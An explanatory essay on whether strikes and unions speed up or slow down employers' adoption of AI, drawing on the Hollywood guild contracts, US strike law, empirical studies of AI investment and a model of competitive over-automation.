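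The strike may even have made AI harder to introduce. A professor who used ChatGPT to comment on essays in an ordinary term might have attracted little attention. During the strike, using it this way looked like strike-breaking, and the university ended up publicly denying that AI could do the job. But the university gave up little by saying so, and could still employ fewer teaching assistants in a few years, when the tools are better.

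### Hollywood's AI contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors started bargaining over AI before it could do much of their work. In 2023, about 11,500 writers struck for 148 days and 160,000 actors for 118 days, and limits on AI were among their main demands.

The Writers Guild of America won terms that remove much of the saving from AI scripts. Under the rules in its guide *Artificial Intelligence*, AI does not count as a writer. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate a draft with AI and pay a writer $40,000 to fix it. With the rule, that writer counts as the first writer and gets $100,000, so the AI draft saves nothing on the fee. A studio must also tell writers if it gives them AI material. It cannot make them use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees.

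The actors won control over digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's voice or appearance. A studio generally needs the actor's consent and has to pay about what the actor would have earned on set. Some actors opposed the deal because it allowed exceptions, such as satire, or because they wanted the union to reject AI altogether.

#### What changed in 2026

Both unions agreed new four-year contracts in 2026. More than 90% of the writers who voted approved theirs on 24 April, a week before the old one expired, according to WGA (2026). Screen Daily reported that the actors' vote was 91.4% in favour. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives details of their terms.

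| Issue | 2023 terms | 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts of scripts | Cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit | None |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train commercial AI | Writers reserved the right to object | Studios must notify the union and discuss payment if asked |
| Replicas made without scanning the actor | Less clear | Same protection as other replicas |
| Replicas that the studio did not make | Consent, but no minimum pay | Minimum pay, and residuals where an actor would get them |
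| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Wholly synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Only for "significant additional value", with possible damages |

The writers gained little on AI in 2026. They can discuss payment when a studio licenses their scripts for AI training, but they have no right to it. Their main concern was the health fund, which will get at least $321 million in extra contributions, according to the WGA. The contract also extends a staffing rule to more streaming shows, which will have to keep two writers besides the head writer during production. The staffing rule may protect more jobs than the AI terms, because a writer who uses AI voluntarily could finish sooner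 and leave less work for others.

The ban on using replicas during a strike directly addresses the danger that AI will do struck work. Without the ban, a studio with a half-finished film would have a strong reason to complete it with copies of the actors. But unions usually strike after a contract has expired, so the ban's value could depend on whether it still binds the studios then.

The actors' union was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax" on synthetic performers, which are not copies of real people. Under the tax, named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, a studio would have paid into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it. Instead, a producer has to show that a synthetic performer adds significant value even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define significant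 value. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay.

Suppose an actor costs $20,000 and a synthetic costs $5,000. The tax would have raised the synthetic's cost to $25,000, so no producer would have used one just to save money. Under the actual terms, a producer who ignores the rules and expects a 25% chance of paying $40,000 in damages would expect to pay $15,000 on average, still less than the actor costs. The delay from following the rules may deter more producers than the damages do. The union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and a month's delay can cost a production far more than one actor.

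#### Where studios use AI

Studios were interested in AI before the 2023 strikes could have influenced them. The Intercept (2023) reported that Netflix was offering up to $900,000 for an AI product manager that July, just after the actors went on strike.

The biggest deals came almost three years later. In March 2026, Netflix paid $587 million for InterPositive, an AI film-making company with fewer than 20 employees. In June, Lionsgate took a stake in the AI video company Runway, and Google invested in the studio A24. eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reports that earlier tools produced six-fingered hands, so improved technology explains the timing better than the strikes do.

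Companies have a financial reason to use AI whether or not workers strike. Netflix has used generative AI on about 300 titles, mostly in post-production. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix used it to make 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost. Netflix also said that some productions could not have afforded certain shots without AI, in which case AI added to the film instead of replacing anyone.

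So far, AI has spread more slowly in writing and acting than in other film work, as would be expected if the union contracts make a difference. Semafor's *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest* reports that a Los Angeles Times survey found more than 10% of Hollywood job adverts were related to AI. Slashdot reported that the adverts covered work such as visual effects, animation and dubbing, but that none was for building AI that writes scripts or creates actors.

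This fits the view that the contracts steered studios away from replacing writers and actors, but there are other explanations. Audiences are sceptical of AI, its legal status is uncertain, and visual effects may be easier to automate. A studio could also buy a script-writing program without advertising for anyone to build it.

Film crews could lose work to AI even if actors don't. The producers of *Young Washington*, a 2026 film, filmed the actors normally and used AI to create their surroundings, which reduces the need to build sets or travel to locations. The actors' contract gives studios no reason to avoid this, and may encourage it by making actors harder to replace than scenery.

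### Whether US employers may automate strikers' jobs

Most American workers have no contract like the actors', so their protection during a strike depends on general labour law, which does not settle whether an employer may permanently automate a striker's job. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, traces the problem to Supreme Court decisions about replacing strikers with other people.

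Workers who strike against an employer's illegal conduct cannot lose their jobs to permanent replacements, whether human or machine. Workers who strike over pay or conditions have less protection, because the Supreme Court allowed employers to hire permanent replacements for them in the Mackay Radio case. Almost 30 years later, in Fleetwood Trailer, it held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back needs "legitimate and substantial business justifications". The court mentioned that an employer might have eliminated a job to improve efficiency, for reasons unrelated to labour relations, but it did not have to rule on that situation.

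Lower courts have issued rulings that each side can cite. In Kurz-Kasch, an appeals court accepted that an employer could refuse to rehire a striker whose job was no longer economical. Another appeals court treated an employer's secrecy about hiring permanent replacements as a sign that it wanted to break the union. None of these decisions is directly about automation.

Gantt proposes that courts presume that automation during a strike is retaliation unless the employer proves a legitimate business reason. The employer might show that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology improved during it. An employer that argues the strike itself made workers too expensive would have to identify the specific costs and show why automation had become more efficient than before.

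One argument for stricter rules on replacing strikers with AI than with other people is that a striker can usually reclaim the job when a human replacement leaves. If AI has taken over the work, no such vacancy opens.

The proposal, though meant to protect strikers, could bring automation forward. It applies to automation that begins after a strike has started, so an employer who expects a strike would have a reason to automate before it. An employer could also take everyone back and automate a year later, when it would be much harder to prove a connection with the strike.

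### How AI could make strikes backfire

The strongest argument that resistance speeds up automation is that a strike can make it worthwhile to set up AI that the employer then keeps. Suppose AI would save a company $150,000 a year in customer support but cost $400,000 to connect and test. The managers want to recover the cost within two years, so they don't buy it. Then the support staff strike for eight weeks, which costs the company $50,000 a week. If the AI takes two weeks to set up and halves the losses for the other six, it saves another $150,000. That raises the two-year saving from $300,000 to $450,000, so the company buys it. When the strike ends, the company has already spent the $400,000, and cancelling the AI would only lose the annual saving.

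This depends on AI being quick to install without the strikers' help. There seems to be no well-documented case of an employer permanently replacing strikers with generative AI.

The closest statistical evidence concerns bad publicity rather than strikes. *Forced to Change?* follows American public companies from 2010 to 2018 and measures AI investment by counting job adverts that ask for AI skills. Companies posted more of these adverts in the year after the media reported on their labour problems. Under a broader definition of AI jobs, a company that would otherwise have posted nine such adverts would post 11 or 12. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year.

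The effect is fairly large, but it isn't clear why it happens. A company with labour problems might want AI to replace people, to help them or to watch them more closely. The study period also ended before ChatGPT appeared. In the same estimates, collective bargaining made almost no difference to AI investment, so the study doesn't directly support the idea that unions hasten AI.

### Signs that unions slow AI down

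A union can slow AI by negotiating limits on it, or by making managers doubt that they will keep the savings it brings. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, reviewed the American evidence and found that higher union pay has often come with less investment and slower job growth. If unions discourage investment in general, they may also discourage investment in AI. AI that replaces workers could be an exception, as robots are in Presidente's model.

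In *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, Park, Lee and colleagues studied how AI investment changed within American public companies over several years following unionisation. This long-difference design removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They measured AI investment from the skills of each company's workforce. Unionisation was associated with more cautious investment in AI, especially where employees felt insecure in their jobs and where AI was likely to disrupt the company's operations.

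The abstract doesn't give the size of the slowdown, which could be large or trivial. An earlier abstract, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, stated that unionisation "constrains" AI investment. The newer one reports only an association between the two and suggests that unions make companies examine their plans more carefully. The newer wording is safer because workers may unionise when a company is already changing in ways that affect its plans for AI.

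Counting skilled staff may also miss a lot of automation. A company that hires no AI specialists can still buy ChatGPT for every office. If unionised companies are more likely to buy AI tools this way, the study would overstate how much unions slow AI down.

Layoffs at UPS, the delivery company, may also support the view that unions slow replacement, though other explanations are possible. In 2024 UPS announced 12,000 job cuts, which its chief executive said AI had partly made possible. New Labor Forum notes that the cuts fell mainly on managers, not on unionised workers. But AI in 2024 was much better at preparing a sales proposal than at delivering a parcel, so UPS might have made the same choice without a union. The drivers had also just won an expensive contract. If that pushed UPS to save money elsewhere, their union may have protected them and sped up the automation of office jobs.

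### Bargaining over how employers use AI

The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, thinks the amount of AI matters less than who decides how to use it. The same program can draft letters for a clerk to approve, replace the clerk, or record how fast the clerk types. An employer with all the bargaining power will choose the most profitable use, while a union can make some uses more expensive or rule them out.

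In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that weaker unions and an eroded minimum wage, not technology, have held down American pay. The institute's November 2026 report, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, adds that workers are best placed to know how AI affects their jobs, and notes that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI.

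The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract is the best example of a union setting limits on AI without banning it. The contract let writers use AI but stopped studios from using it to cut writers' pay. Las Vegas hospitality workers won retraining in 2023 for people whose jobs AI changes or replaces. Journalists at the Financial Times won the right to bargain over the effects of new technology after the company had offered only to discuss them.

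These terms show what unions can negotiate, but not what employers would have done without them. A studio that never planned to replace its writers, for example, gives up nothing by promising not to. Bargaining also can't directly help most private-sector workers in the United States, since only 6% of them belonged to a union in 2023.

Park and colleagues offer some broader support. They found that AI investment was more strongly linked to a company's value at unionized companies, particularly if employees were involved in decisions and felt secure. Unions might help a company use AI well by telling managers what the software gets wrong.

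But the same result could appear if unions did nothing more than stop the weaker projects. Suppose a company has two AI projects of equal cost, one returning 10% and the other 2%. If it does both, its average return is 6%. If the union's objections lead it to drop the weaker project, the average rises to 10%, although the union has improved neither project and the company has given up a small profit.

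### Competition without any resistance

Companies also replace people with AI when nobody is on strike. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Salesforce, a software company, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. Managers sometimes blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, but neither company was responding to a strike.

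Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how competition can push firms to automate too much even by their own standards. Workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry. In their model, each firm automates a share of its jobs equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k

where:

- s is the saving on each job, the wage minus the cost of AI.
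- ℓ is the sales that the whole industry loses when one worker loses a job.
- N is the number of firms, so ℓ/N is the loss to the firm that automates.
- k sets how quickly integration becomes more expensive as a firm moves from easy jobs to hard ones.

With the paper's illustrative figures and a wage of $100,000, AI costs $30,000 per job, so s is $70,000. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay, so each loses $70,000 in income. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is $35,000. With seven firms, each bears only $5,000 of that loss. Integration costs nothing for the easiest job and $100,000 for the hardest, rising steadily in between. Each firm therefore automates the jobs that cost up to $65,000 to integrate, which are 65% of its jobs.

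If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%. But no firm gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when its rivals automated.

Nobody resists automation in this example, so it provides a baseline for measuring the effect of resistance. The same formula shows what happens if pay changes, or if workers win $10,000 in severance for each automated job. Severance reduces the saving from automation, but workers spend half of their severance on the industry's products.

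| Situation | Saving per job | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | $70,000 | 65% |
| Pay 10% higher | $80,000 | 75% |
| Pay 10% lower | $60,000 | 56% |
| Severance | $60,000 | 56% |
| Pay 10% higher, with severance | $70,000 | 65% |

A raise increases automation here, as Hicks would have expected, and severance reduces it by about the same amount. But even when workers accept a 10% pay cut, they lose more than half of the jobs. On these figures, avoiding conflict with employers would save some jobs but not most of them.

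The weakest assumption is that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. Paralegals rarely hire law firms. If workers spent nothing on their industry's products, each firm would automate 70% of its jobs, whether the firms decided separately or together. The trap would disappear, but firms would still cut those jobs because AI costs so much less than people in this example. The model also has firms decide only once, so it shows how much they automate but not how soon.

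Resistance would matter more if AI cost almost as much as the workers it replaced. If it cost $95,000 per job instead of $30,000, each firm's share of the lost sales would cancel out the $5,000 saving, and no firm would automate any jobs. A 10% raise would then lead each firm to automate about 10% of its jobs. Workers whose employers are close to undecided about AI therefore have the most reason to worry that a pay demand will backfire.

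Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation because it is the only policy they considered that fully corrects the problem. In the original example, a tax of $30,000 per automated job would make each firm account for the losses it causes its rivals and stop automating at 35%. Unlike a raise, the tax makes AI more expensive without making people more expensive.
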